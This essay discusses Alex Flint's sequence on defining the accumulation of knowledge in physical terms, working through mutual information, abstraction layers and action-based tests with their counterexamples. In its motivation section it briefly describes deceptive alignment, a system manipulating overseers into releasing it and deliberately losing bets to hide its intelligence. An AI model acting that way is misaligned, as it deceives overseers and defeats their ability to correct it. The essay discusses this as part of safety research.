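# Alex Flint's "Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge"

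## What does Flint ask, and what would count as an answer?

*Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* is an essay by Alex Flint, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to build capable machines whose actions benefit people and other living things. He posted it on the forum LessWrong on 24 May 2021 as the first of six posts in a sequence called *The accumulation of knowledge*. Flint asks what has to happen physically in one part of the world for that part to come to know more. He had tried to answer in terms of correspondence. A map corresponds to a coastline because its marks are arranged like the headlands, and perhaps a brain or a computer memory holds knowledge because its physical arrangement reflects the things outside it in a similar way. He tried four definitions, most of them variations on this idea, and found counterexamples to all of them.

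### The shipping container

Flint poses the problem with a closed shipping container that holds animals, plants and computer systems. Someone claims that knowledge is accumulating in one region of the container. Flint asks what this claim means at the level of physics and how anyone could test it. The tester isn't told whether the region holds a mouse's brain, a hard disk or a lump of soil. The tester does have the configuration of the region (the complete physical arrangement of everything in it), the configuration of its environment (the rest of the container), and the laws by which both change.

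In a container full of animals, the tester can at least recognise a mouse. Flint's next version removes that help by using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each either on or off, which all update together in steps. An "on" cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. An "off" cell switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. People have built logic gates and whole computers from patterns of cells using these rules alone, as Flint describes in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021). The claim now concerns a block of cells somewhere in a large grid. The tester does not know how the supposed knowledge is encoded, where any supposed agent ends and its surroundings begin, or what mechanism carries out any computation. Flint provides only a snapshot of the grid, but the tester can run it forward and watch, because the rules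 determine every later state.

The most abstract version has no notion of space. The state of the system is a list of numbers x, and a transition function f turns the list at one time step into the list at the next, so x(t+1) = f(x(t)). The region is a selection of entries, say the first fifty out of a thousand, and the claim is that knowledge is accumulating in those fifty. Any account of that claim has to be about how the fifty entries behave and how they relate to the other 950, because the system contains nothing else, and this makes correspondence a natural first guess.

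In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), a later post in the sequence, Flint restates the challenge by asking what would physically distinguish an artifact that carries instructions for building advanced technology from two other objects. One is an ordinary rock, which carries no such instructions. The other is a video camera that has drifted through space since the universe began and holds an immense amount of footage.

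### Why he asks

Humans currently have more influence over the planet's future than anything else on it. Flint attributes this partly to their ability to understand their environment and use that understanding to choose actions likely to achieve a goal. Natural selection does something similar over many lifetimes, as the genome comes to reflect features of the environment, and Flint sees no need to separate genetic knowledge from individual learning for his purposes. These examples lead to his current hypothesis that knowledge of one's environment is a prerequisite to power over it. If the hypothesis is right, growing knowledge is an early sign of growing power.

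Such a sign would be useful because machine learning is largely a search through an enormous space of possible programs for one that scores well, and the engineers who run the search may have little idea how the winning program works. Flint's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly accumulates knowledge about the behaviour of the people in its household. A good theory of knowledge might let engineers discover this capacity before they release the vacuum. It might also let someone notice the accumulation as it happens and switch the vacuum off, or limit what it can learn from the start.

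Flint clarified in a reply to a commenter that he would be less worried by a vacuum that had only recorded videos of people, even if the videos contained all the basic data needed to work out human psychology. He is looking for information in a form ready for use, "something like action-readiness", and he concedes that calling this knowledge may stretch the ordinary meaning of the word.

The same commenter suggested judging what a system knows by which bets it is willing to take. Flint agreed that this is a good measure when it is available, but a deceptive system might lose money on purpose for a while to seem less intelligent than it is. He mainly has in mind "deceptive alignment", a term he takes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In this case, a system comes to understand its training process while still in training, and then produces whatever outputs will persuade its overseers to release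 it. The system must first accumulate knowledge about its training, so there would be knowledge to find inside it even if every answer it gave was a lie. Flint therefore wants a definition of knowledge that lets him look for it directly in a system's internals, though he says this may be impossible.

He also has a more theoretical motive, which would hold even if powerful AI turned out to need new insights into the nature of intelligence. The usual model of agency separates an agent from its environment, with observations going in, actions coming out and a fixed decision procedure in between. Real agents are made of the same stuff as their surroundings, with no clean boundary between the two. Flint's earlier essay, *The ground of optimization*, avoids the split by looking at whole systems. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad range of starting configurations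 towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak example. A computer converging on the square root of two also qualifies, since it will still converge if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. So does a team of people building a house, who will replace walls that somebody removes overnight.

Flint thinks that, of these three, only the house-builders accumulate knowledge in reaching their target, and that this might be what separates agency from optimization in general. He does not insist on this, and asks whether knowledge is real in the sense of being a fundamental aspect of everything that can act effectively towards a goal, or is only "a fuzzy intermediate quantity" that some intelligent systems acquire and others do without.

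### What a definition has to do

Flint lists three requirements for a definition. First, it should give necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge to accumulate, and any entity that exerts goal-directed influence over the future must meet them. Second, it should describe in terms of physics what happens when knowledge accumulates in a region of space, without presupposing any particular structure inside or outside that region. Third, it should not treat "agent" or "computer" as ontologically fundamental, meaning as basic ingredients of the world that need no explanation. It may still define those terms and use humans, robots and digital computers as examples and counterexamples.

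He also names two non-goals: practical means for detecting the accumulation of knowledge in a system, and practical means for limiting it. He wants the theory for both purposes, but presumably thinks one should define knowledge before trying to measure it. *Defining optimization*, an undated page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, notes the same gap between definition and test: a formal definition can settle whether a given system is optimizing without giving anyone a practical way to find out. Flint still needs a definition that people can apply at least approximately, since one that they couldn't would meet all three of his requirements without helping the owners of the vacuum.

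The clause about goal-directed influence requires that everything with such influence count as accumulating knowledge, but it doesn't restrict what else may count. A definition on which every region of every system accumulates knowledge all the time would therefore satisfy the clause, even though it would also count rocks, soil and the steel walls of the container. The word "sufficient" rules this definition out, because meeting the conditions has to be enough for knowledge really to be accumulating. A finished definition would settle whether it really is, but there isn't one yet, so in practice Flint falls back on judgements about cases, such as that a rock surely knows nothing about human affairs.

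He does have a rough guide for those judgements. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint calls effective goal-directed action the "informal goalpost" against which he had compared each earlier definition. A rock takes no actions, so it does not meet this standard. But excluding the rock on that ground also assumes that whatever cannot act towards a goal has no knowledge. Flint never lists this as a requirement, and it would fit poorly with his reply to a commenter that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, which does not act either, contains actionable knowledge. His counterexamples are therefore about as strong as the intuitions behind them, and nothing in the stated requirements stops a reader from saying that rocks know things.

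In other cases the clause may be too strong. One of Flint's examples is a simple computer-driven go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. It gets round the whole course this way without building a model of the track. If getting round a track despite the walls is goal-directed influence, the kart must be accumulating knowledge, which is the opposite of what Flint wants to say. He could reply that the kart's influence over the future is too slight to matter, but that leaves open how much influence is enough.

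A harder case came up in the comments on Flint's Game of Life post. Flint had proposed that any pattern that starts small and ends up controlling a much larger region must do so through perception, cognition and action of a recognisably AI-like kind. A commenter, itaibn0, objected that discovering such a pattern might take great intelligence, but that once someone had found a working strategy they could hard-code it, and the pattern itself would need very little intelligence. Flint replied that this might be true in the Game of Life, but that he doesn't think directed influence over the future is possible in our universe without intelligence, so he would want to know what makes our universe different. If itaibn0 is right about even one artificial universe, the pattern there would steer its world using what its designer had learned, and might accumulate almost no knowledge itself.

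Trees raise the same difficulty. A tree overcomes many kinds of damage as it grows to full size, but its genome stays the same throughout its life. The learning, if it can be called that, happened in its ancestors. We can keep the requirement by considering the whole lineage over millions of years, and Flint's willingness to count genetic knowledge suggests that he would. But the requirement applies to an "entity", while the original problem supplies only a region. A definition that presupposes no structure would have to explain which region, over what period, goes with which entity.

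This all depends on what "goal-directed influence" means, which Flint does not define. His notion of an optimizing system is too broad, since it includes the ball in the valley. *The ground of optimization* classes a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent, so goal-directedness must be narrower. If it is optimization by means of accumulated knowledge, as he half suspects, then the requirement is true by definition and cannot test anything. One could instead appeal to robustness. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley will lift it over a barrier that would have stopped it under gravity alone, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of interference. This gives the requirement some content again. But the essay describes the systems from bare ball to ball-plus-robot as a continuous gradient, so robustness does not settle where goal-directed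 influence starts.

### Existing accounts of knowledge

Flint ends his sequence by reviewing what others have said about knowledge, and he finds most of it disappointing. The obvious candidate is probability theory, which treats knowledge as degrees of belief in claims about the world. These degrees obey the laws of probability, and knowledge accumulates as one updates them on evidence. Flint accepts this as guidance for designing a reasoning machine from scratch. His objection concerns machines that already exist and that nobody designed in detail. One might take a neural network apart and find that it approximately carries out this kind of updating, but that would take a lot of work, and one would have to repeat it for each network. He compares probability theory to the assembly manual for a particular desktop computer, which would be a poor definition of computation. Humans are also a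 problem for the theory, as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah points out in a comment on the essay, because they create knowledge without being ideal probabilistic reasoners.

Philosophers have mostly approached the question differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), much of the twentieth-century literature started from the view that knowledge is justified true belief. On this view, a subject S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. Counterexamples are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, but the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described one in about 770. Travellers looking for water on a hot day think they see some ahead. They are seeing a mirage, but when they reach the spot, there happens to be water under a rock. Their belief was true and they had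 good reason for it, yet they don't seem to have known it, because they were only lucky. Philosophers responded by adding a fourth condition, for instance that the belief must not rest on any falsehood, but others found counterexamples to these additions, and no analysis has won wide acceptance.

Flint's main complaint is that this literature begins with subjects who have beliefs. If we are given only a region of a shipping container, we don't know whether it contains a subject, let alone what the subject believes, so we can't apply the formula. That seems right, and it is enough for his purposes. He also complains that philosophers are fixated on the meanings of the words "know" and "believe", which is less fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists do see themselves as analysing a concept, but others are trying to identify what knowledge itself consists of,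 much as a chemist analyses a sample. Flint's impression that nobody had considered an alternative to starting from subjects is also wrong, since some philosophers have started from physical information. And his own method is much closer to the one he finds disappointing than he acknowledges. He looks for necessary and sufficient conditions and rejects each proposal when he thinks of a case it gets wrong. Verhaegh argues in *Justified True Belief* (2025), a history of the research programme, that this style of inquiry is older than Gettier's paper. Its record gives little reason to expect quick success.

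Readers may also confuse the theory in Flint's title with the correspondence theory of truth, a much older idea. That theory, in the broad sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, holds that truth consists in a relation to reality, and it applies to beliefs, statements, sentences or propositions. Truth in this sense does not require a knower. If nobody looks at a flipped coin, "it landed heads" may be true without anyone knowing it. Flint asks about regions of physical systems, which are not true or false, at least until somebody has worked out what, if anything, they represent. Someone could therefore accept the correspondence theory of truth and still not know how to test the claim about the container.

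Rejecting the theory would not help either. Gordon Worley, another LessWrong writer, argued in January 2022 that it rests on an unnecessary metaphysical assumption, that there is a territory for our maps to match. He thought it better to call beliefs true to the extent that they predict experience. But Flint stipulates a territory in his thought experiments, the container and everything in it, and someone who shared Worley's doubts about truth could still ask which parts of that territory have knowledge of the rest.

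## Why does correspondence with the environment not pick out knowledge?

In Flint's first three definitions, knowledge is some kind of match between a region and its environment. He moved from each definition to the next because of a counterexample.

### Resemblance at a single moment

Under Flint's first definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when the region increasingly resembles the whole system, as a chart does while someone is drawing it. He makes this more exact by comparing an image of the map with an image of the territory. The tester converts both to greyscale, aligns them, and plots every pair of matching points on a graph, with the map's shade on one axis and the territory's on the other. Suppose the sea is white on the chart and dark in an aerial photograph, while the land is grey on the chart and bright in the photograph. The pairs will form two clumps, so a point's shade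 on the chart helps predict its shade in the photograph, even for someone who doesn't know where the point is. The same method works for "on" and "off" cells in the Game of Life, or for figurines in a military planning room, whose positions one can plot against the coordinates of the cities they represent.

A paper chart passes this test, but the same chart saved as a computer file fails it, even though the file depends on the coastline just as much. The computer may have compressed the image and scattered the pieces across its disk, so no place on the disk corresponds to a particular point on the coast.

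If we drop the requirement that the layouts match and let the tester pair points in any way that works, almost anything counts as a map. For example, if the coastline image consists of a thousand black and white points, the tester can match each black point to a dark grain in a lump of soil and each white point to a light one, and the soil then passes as a perfect map. Flint concludes that no notion of resemblance defined on a single configuration can give both necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge. The computer file alone doesn't prove this, but the file and the soil together make it plausible, unless something else, such as the effort of decoding, limits which pairings count.

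### Mutual information over many runs

The soil is a bad chart because it would have looked the same if the coast had been different. Flint's second definition accounts for this by comparing many runs of the same system. Under this definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when the mutual information between the region and its environment increases.

Mutual information depends on entropy. The entropy of a configuration X is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it, and its formula is H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), where p(x) is the probability of each possible configuration. The mutual information between X and Y is

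I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If X and Y have nothing to do with each other, identifying the pair takes as many questions as identifying each separately, and the mutual information is zero. Any saving on the pair is what X and Y reveal about each other.

In Flint's example, a computer scans the shipping container with a camera to find an object and records the object's location in memory. Let X be the location, which is equally likely to be any of eight places, and let Y be the state of the memory, which starts blank in every run. Then H(X) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so three yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities are enough to identify the location.

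| Stage of the scan | H(X) | H(Y) | H(X,Y) | I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory still blank | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Memory records which half of the container the object is in | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Memory records the exact place | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last row would be the same under any code that gives each place a different entry, so the chart saved as a file is no longer a problem. The tester doesn't need to know that the region contains a computer. But mutual information is calculated from probabilities, and a single snapshot doesn't provide any. Flint therefore proposes to run the system many times with the object in different places and record how often each configuration of the region occurs with each configuration of the environment.

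The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) show that swapping X and Y does not change their mutual information. So if we draw the region around the object instead of the computer, the definition has the odd implication that the object has learned three bits about the computer.

### The computer's case and the orbiting rock

Flint's own objection is that the computer's metal case can also end up with high mutual information with the object's position. Light in the container bounces off the object and reaches everything with a line of sight to it, including the camera and the case. Each photon that hits the case may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, and over time these tiny changes come to depend on where the object is. If they fully record the position, the case has three bits of mutual information with it, the same as the computer inside. Flint gives a larger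 example in his framing post, where a rock in orbit accumulates an enormous amount of information about human affairs from light that has bounced off the Earth.

The physics behind the first half of this story is sound. In *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, Riedel and Zurek (2010) calculated how much scattered light reveals about the object that scattered it. They modelled a small sphere in a quantum combination of two positions, applied the formula above with the quantum version of entropy, and counted how many separate batches of photons would each reveal nearly everything about the position. For a grain of dust a thousandth of a millimetre across, one microsecond of sunlight produces about 100 million such batches.

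Their calculation concerns photons in flight, but Flint needs the information to survive in a solid. In a follow-up, *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination*, Riedel and Zurek (2011) note that when the parts of an environment interact strongly with one another, as air molecules do, they scramble the record until nobody can extract it from any accessible fraction. The atoms of a rock also interact strongly. This might make the imprint impossible to read in practice, but the definition still fails, because it uses the complete configuration of the region. Scrambling inside the rock leaves the total information unchanged, at least if the laws are reversible, and the rock loses information only as it leaks out, for instance as heat. In *Redundant Records of the Past*, Strasberg (2026) makes the general point that quantum mutual information counts all correlations, whether or not they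 are locally accessible. Flint similarly concludes that mutual information doesn't measure whether information is useful or accessible.

### What varies between the runs?

Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, replied that the computer's case need not be a counterexample. Many things besides the object affect the photons and the case, and if we are uncertain about them, we may learn nothing about the object from the marks. He compared this to a one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a random key. Let A be one bit of the message, B one bit of the key, and C = A ⊕ B, which is 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. If B is a fair coin flip, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A is. Then H(A) = 1, H(C) = 1 and H(A,C) = 2, so I(A;C) = 0. But if B is 0 in every run, C always equals A, and if B is 1 in every run, C is always the opposite of A. In both cases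 the mutual information is one bit.

In the container, A is the position of the object, B is the background noise and C is the mark on the case. Varma's reply works if the noise is as random as a fair coin. If B is 0 three-quarters of the time, each mark still carries about 0.19 bits of information about A, and this information accumulates over marks with independent noise. A majority vote over 101 of them would be wrong less than once in 100,000 tries. Similarly, in Riedel and Zurek's models, perfectly uniform light from all directions leaves no readable copy of the object's position, because the directions of the photons are already completely random. But Riedel and Zurek call this situation very unnatural, and their later paper found that records still form in partly random light, only more slowly.

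The reply also changes the question slightly, because Flint's definition compares the region with its whole environment. The noise may come from that environment. Suppose, for example, that B is the position of a second object in the container. C alone gives no information about either A or B individually, but it shows whether they match. The mutual information between C and the pair is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 bit, so the case has still gained one bit of information about its environment. If the noise instead comes from inside the case and can still be inspected, then B is part of the region, and someone who has both B and C can work out A. Varma has shown that the case may contain no knowledge of the object we care about, but to use this result Flint would have to name a target, and his definition doesn't include one.

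The larger problem is that someone has to decide what B does. Varma describes this in terms of a prior, the probabilities one assigns before looking, and grants that an observer with a more certain prior would see the marks as accumulating knowledge, giving photographic film as an example. Flint wanted to avoid relying on an observer, so the probabilities have to come from the runs. But the laws of physics don't determine which runs to include. If every run of a deterministic system starts from the same configuration, the runs are identical, so every entropy is zero and even the computer with the camera counts as gaining no knowledge. If only the object moves between runs, the case counts as gaining as much knowledge as the computer. If every atom in the container varies at random, the container will almost never hold a working computer. We get the answer we wanted if we vary the object and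 the background light but hold the computer fixed, which requires already knowing where the computer is.

Physicists and philosophers have met the same difficulty. Rogers (2007), in *Is Dretske's Theory of Information Naturalistically Grounded?*, points out that statistical physics defines entropy relative to an ensemble, a collection of possible states with probabilities, and that it can be ambiguous which ensemble is appropriate for a system that changes over time. Flint's container is closed, and in a completely closed system with deterministic laws, one exact state fixes all the others, so information has no alternatives to rule out. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who had tried to base knowledge on physical information, dealt with this by treating some conditions as fixed. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door only if we assume that the wires are intact and that no demon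 is pressing the button. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), builds the assumption into the definition. For him, information is a relation between a signal, a state of affairs and a set of background data, which nobody has to know. Information is then not merely subjective, because what a signal indicates relative to given data is a matter of fact. But a tester who has only a region and a set of laws lacks the background data that this definition requires.

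### Knowledge of oneself

Flint also wants to allow for knowledge that a system has about itself. His example is a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. He argues that mutual information cannot register this, because any variable has perfect mutual information with itself. The formula agrees:

I(X;X) = H(X) + H(X) − H(X,X) = H(X),

since identifying X twice takes no more questions than identifying it once. Comparing the computer with the whole container, itself included, also gives H(X), for the same reason. On this measure a rock is a perfect map of itself.

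Flint infers that the computer's information about itself is constant over time. This doesn't follow, because that information is H(X), the entropy of the computer's configuration at a given moment across all the runs, which can change. In the scan of the container, the memory began blank in every run and ended in one of eight states, so the computer's entropy rose by three bits. By this measure, the computer would have gained self-knowledge, although it had learned only where something else was. Filling the memory with random noise from outside would also raise the entropy.

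In Flint's own example, however, his conclusion happens to be right. Suppose the processor has one of eight equally likely designs and the memory starts blank. The entropy of the whole computer is three bits both before and after the scan, since the diagram in memory varies only when the processor does. So the measure rises when the computer stores noise but not when it records its own design, which makes it worse than a measure that never changes.

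We can partly solve this by drawing the region around the memory alone and counting the processor as part of its environment. The mutual information then rises from zero to three bits, as it should. But to do this, we again have to know which part of the computer is the memory.

### Digital abstraction layers

The third definition tries to define accessibility in physical terms. A digital abstraction layer groups a system's low-level configurations into high-level ones, so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a computer's memory cell, electrons can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but the circuits respond only to whether the cell is "high" or "low". Knowing which cells are high and which are low is enough to predict the computer's next step, without knowing where any electron is. In DNA, the atoms of a base can also be arranged in many slightly different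 ways, which biologists group into four molecules, A, C, G and T. Two yes-or-no questions identify the molecule, so each base stores at most two bits, even though describing its atoms would take more.

Most groupings don't have this predictive property. People have built a pattern in the Game of Life that runs a second, larger Game of Life, in which each big cell consists of thousands of small ones. Knowing which big cells are on is enough to predict which will be on next, but someone who knows only whether each row of small cells has an odd or even number of "on" cells can't predict whether those numbers will be odd or even at the next step.

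Under the revised definition, knowledge accumulates when the high-level configuration of a layer in the region gains mutual information with the low-level configuration of the system. This includes genomes, computer memories and perhaps the connections in a brain. It excludes the rock and the computer's casing because a displaced electron or a broken bond doesn't change their high-level configurations.

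Flint needs to say more about which groupings count. If every configuration has its own group, the grouping ignores no detail and exact laws predict the next group as well as anything could, but every photon mark on the rock would count again. He can't rule this grouping out on the ground that the rock's next configuration depends on incoming light as well as on the rock, because the computer's next configuration also depends on the input from its camera. He would presumably add that a layer must leave out a good deal of detail, as all his examples do.

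The definition also mistakenly compares the layer with the whole system. Because the whole system includes the region, its low-level configuration already determines the high-level one. If Y is the high-level configuration and W is the configuration of the whole system, then H(Y,W) = H(W) and I(Y;W) = H(Y). The measure is again just an entropy, so a memory filling up with random bits would count as accumulating knowledge at the greatest possible rate. Flint thinks that the layer explains self-knowledge, because the computer with the microscope gains high-level information while the rock doesn't. The computer does gain some, but it would gain as much by storing coin flips. Comparing the layer only with what lies outside it would solve the coin-flip problem, provided that the flips left no trace elsewhere.

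### The data recorder

Flint abandons the definition for a different reason. A computer that only stores its camera's images has a suitable digital layer, and it has at least as much mutual information with its environment as a computer that uses the images to build a model. Flint thinks it is wrong to say that such a recorder has more knowledge than a human who forgets the original observations but can build models and act on them. The definition would also imply that the robot vacuum from his introduction became less knowledgeable when it replaced its recordings of people with a theory of their psychology.

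A theorem called the data processing inequality shows that no adjustment of the layer will help. Let X be the environment, D the stored data and M a model that the computer calculates from D without looking at X again. Then

I(X;M) ≤ I(X;D).

Someone who has D can calculate M, so they learn exactly as much about X from D and M together as from D alone. They also learn at least as much from both as from M alone. So M cannot contain more information about X than D does. The result also holds if the calculation involves random steps, as long as the randomness has nothing to do with X.

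Flint says that on a mutual information view, trading data for a model is "always a net decrease in knowledge", which is too strong. The two sides of the inequality are equal whenever D gives no information about X beyond what M gives. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines it as one that leaves the mutual information unchanged. If you toss a bent coin a thousand times to find out how bent it is, the number of heads is as informative as the full list of tosses, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bend. In the container, a thousand frames of video and the single entry "place five" may each carry three bits about where the object is. A computer that keeps its recordings alongside the model loses no information.

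The objection still holds, because it requires only that modelling never adds mutual information with the environment. Suppose the camera switches off in the evening and the computer spends the night turning a day of footage into a model it can use to predict what people will do. By morning it seems to know more, but its mutual information with the world outside has not increased, so by the definition no knowledge has accumulated. This is a better counterexample than the comparison with the recorder. Flint agrees that the recorder has some knowledge, and a definition of when knowledge accumulates doesn't have to rank a recorder against a human, but it does have to count what the computer gained overnight. The case also undermines Flint's remark, after discussing the computer, that accumulating information seems necessary but not sufficient for accumulating knowledge. The computer may have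 needed the information it already had, but it accumulated knowledge without gaining more.

### Accepting that rocks know things

One commenter, duck_master, defended the mutual information account of knowledge. He argued that the rock does know about human affairs, because someone who examined it for long enough could recover them, along with the rock's history and even the workings of quantum gravity. He thought all of Flint's supposed counterexamples were forms of knowledge, and that what an object knows depends on the level at which we describe it. As a quantum object the rock knows about us, but as a visible lump it knows only roughly what it is made of and how its largest cracks run. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view. duck_master answered that knowledge as a whole can't be absent, but an object can lack knowledge of a particular fact if it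 has no relationship to that fact.

The view that the rock, the recorder and the modeller all know about us is consistent, and nothing in the mathematics counts against it. Flint didn't try to refute it. He accepted that one could extract all this information from the rock, and in the same reply he asked for "action-readiness" as well. A measure that counts all three as knowing about us can't help the owner of a robot vacuum decide when to switch it off.

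duck_master then tried to define this narrower notion. A thing has actionable knowledge of a fact, he suggested, if it contains a representation so simple that an agent with access to it could act on the fact without much difficulty. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes of what it saw (scrambled summaries that nobody can feasibly reverse) would then have knowledge, but not actionable knowledge. Flint liked the emphasis on action but doubted that simplicity was enough. If he carved the moon's path into a piece of wood over many nights, the carving would be a very simple representation, yet it would not be actionable in the way that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics is, even one stored in the more complicated form of a PDF.

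## Must knowledge be used? The case of the sailing ship

The computer that modelled its footage overnight gained new abilities but no new information, so Flint's fourth definition is based on action. Under this definition, knowledge accumulates when an entity's actions become increasingly fine-tuned to a particular configuration of its environment.

### The satellite tracker

Flint's first example is a computer that has to send a message to a satellite without knowing where the satellite is. It scans the sky for radio signals and combines many noisy readings to estimate the satellite's position. It has only enough power to transmit once, so it needs to get the position right first.

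We can graph the computer's chance of eventually succeeding for each place the satellite might be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are eight possible places and the chance starts at 90% for all of them. The graph is then a flat line. Just before transmission, the computer has settled on place five. It will almost certainly succeed if the satellite is there and almost certainly fail if it is anywhere else, so the graph now has a single sharp peak.

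Learning has made the computer depend more on how the world is. Flint calls this counter-intuitive, because we usually think knowledge makes people more flexible. He gives a second example, in which someone who grew up in a community without technology struggles to find food and housing in the modern world until a stranger teaches them to use a search engine. They would now do better in many possible worlds but worse in those where search engines give false answers, and there are far more physically possible ways for a search engine to be wrong than right.

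But a peak shows only that the computer has settled on one answer. A tracker locked on to the wrong place has an equally sharp peak. Flint says the peak will match the world if we have set up the learning process well. That is a second condition, and without it the definition would count confident errors as knowledge.

### Moving the kart

Flint then turns the idea into a test, in which he "kidnaps" an agent from one environment and puts it in another. With a go-kart, the steps are:

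1. Let the kart drive on one course.
2. Freeze the world as the kart enters a turn, and swap the course for a different one.
3. Unfreeze the world and score how well the kart drives.
4. Compare this with the score of an identical kart that was on the second course from the start.
5. Repeat with many similar courses and average the differences.

The kart's knowledge of course e is the average of S(e′) − S(e→e′) over all other courses e′, where S(e′) is the score of a kart that started on e′ and S(e→e′) is the score of one moved there from e. The scores below are invented and cover a single swap from a right turn to a left turn.

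| Kart | Started on the left-turn course | Moved there from a right turn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the track using a camera | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Does the same, but records all its sensor data | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Does the same without recording, on tyres that wear to suit the course | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The first kart has already begun a right turn and needs several observations to discover that the track has changed. The second would have driven straight into the wall on either course, so the swap makes no difference to its performance. This result depends on the timing, because a kart that has just bumped into a wall and corrected to the right will meet the left turn at a bad angle. The third kart has a disk full of data, but the data has no effect on its steering. The test therefore gives the answer Flint wanted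 about the data recorder, which was a counterexample to his previous definition.

The fourth kart is a problem because the test counts its tyre wear as knowledge of the course. It has spent so long on right turns that its tyres now grip better in them, so it handles the left turn worse than a kart whose tyres have worn the other way. A kart that had picked up mud on a wet course might also do badly on a dry one, but we can exclude the mud by running the swap in both directions. If the mud amounted to knowledge of the wet course, the muddy kart should beat a newcomer there, and it doesn't. The kart with worn tyres does beat newcomers on its own course, so it passes this stricter test too.

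Flint could accept that result, since he counts genetic knowledge as knowledge, and a plant whose genome suits its local soil would pass the test in the same way. But natural selection preserved the plant's genes because they worked, whereas the tyres would have worn down even if this had made the kart slower. The test compares only performance, so it can show that something fits its environment, but not that it fits because of anything like learning.

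The test can also miss knowledge. Suppose a robot vacuum has learned a lot about human psychology in one home, and we move it to another. People there behave much the same way, so the vacuum does as well as one that had been there all along, and the difference is zero. Flint asks for environments similar to the original, which makes this outcome more likely. A tester could reveal the knowledge by choosing a home where people behaved very differently, but would first have to suspect what the vacuum had learned.

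Fast learners are a further difficulty. Flint notes that even a kart designed for shape-shifting courses would show some loss if its model took time to build. But a kart that rebuilt its model in a tenth of a second would lose very little, however much it had known before the swap. Someone also has to decide which part of the system is the kart and what counts as driving well, and a tester who has only fifty numbers out of a thousand knows neither.

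### The ship that sinks

Flint gives up the definition because of a different case. A ship's crew sails along a coast and draws an accurate chart of it, but the ship sinks before anyone has used or copied the chart. Nobody's actions ever depend on the chart, so by the definition there is no knowledge on board. Yet a visitor to the ship would have seen an accurate chart being drawn. Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the chart is knowledge just because nobody used it.

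One could object that drawing the chart is itself a task. If we moved the ship to another coast halfway through, its chart would join parts of two different coastlines, and would be worse than the chart of a ship that had started at the second coast. So the ship would pass the test for knowledge after all. But the recording kart would also pass if we scored it on making a faithful record of a single course. The definition needs a rule for which tasks count, and Flint doesn't give one.

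A lost chart has no influence over the future, so a definition can deny that it was knowledge and still meet Flint's requirement about entities with such influence. If knowledge was accumulating on board, fine-tuned action is not necessary for knowledge, and the definition fails for that reason. But the only evidence that it was accumulating is our intuition about what the visitor sees.

A commenter called Pattern didn't think the case was much of a problem, because the ship was acquiring information, and knowledge may be lost when its holder dies. Flint replied that he would also say the ship had knowledge and lost it, but that under the fourth definition it never had any. To rule out the answer that the ship might have survived and used its chart, he imagined one sailing unawares into a storm that was certain to destroy it. He also had a practical concern, since a robot vacuum with a model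 of human psychology would worry him whether or not it acted on the model.

The fourth definition can handle some of this. The satellite tracker counts as having knowledge before it transmits, because its eventual success already depends on where the satellite is. If a tester could run a deceptive system forward to the day it acted, what the system had learned would make a difference too. Nobody can do this with a real household, but the definition doesn't have to be a practical test.

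The storm-bound ship is harder because its chart will never be of use to anyone. The same could be true of the vacuum's model of human psychology. If the owner discovers the model and switches the vacuum off in time, the vacuum never acts on what it learned, so under the fourth definition there was no knowledge for the owner to worry about. A warning based on this definition would be little help, because heeding it would make it false. I think this is a better reason to reject the definition than the intuition about the visitor.

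### What someone could do with the chart

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Flint's post, suggested that we class charts as knowledge before seeing anyone use a particular one because we expect the world to contain people who can read them. He thought that trying to predict this readability from the positions of the chart's atoms would give odd results unless one also modelled the surroundings in terms of agents who might read it. This would explain why the storm doesn't change our judgement about the chart. It also fits the vacuum case, where the most likely reader of the model is the vacuum itself. But it makes the chart's status as knowledge depend on things outside the chart, and Flint would still have to define a reader in physical terms.

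John Wentworth suggested a model from economics. We usually imagine that agents receive information and then choose an action. He instead lets an agent choose a separate action for every possible state of the world, and treats missing information as a constraint on those choices. If s(w) is what the agent can observe in world w, and a(w) is the action it takes there, the constraint is:

if s(w₁) = s(w₂), then a(w₁) = a(w₂).

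Wentworth's example is a medieval smith who wants to treat iron differently depending on its composition. If he can't tell two kinds of iron apart, he must treat them the same way. A piece of paper with a different symbol for each kind lets him treat them differently, provided he can respond to the symbols.

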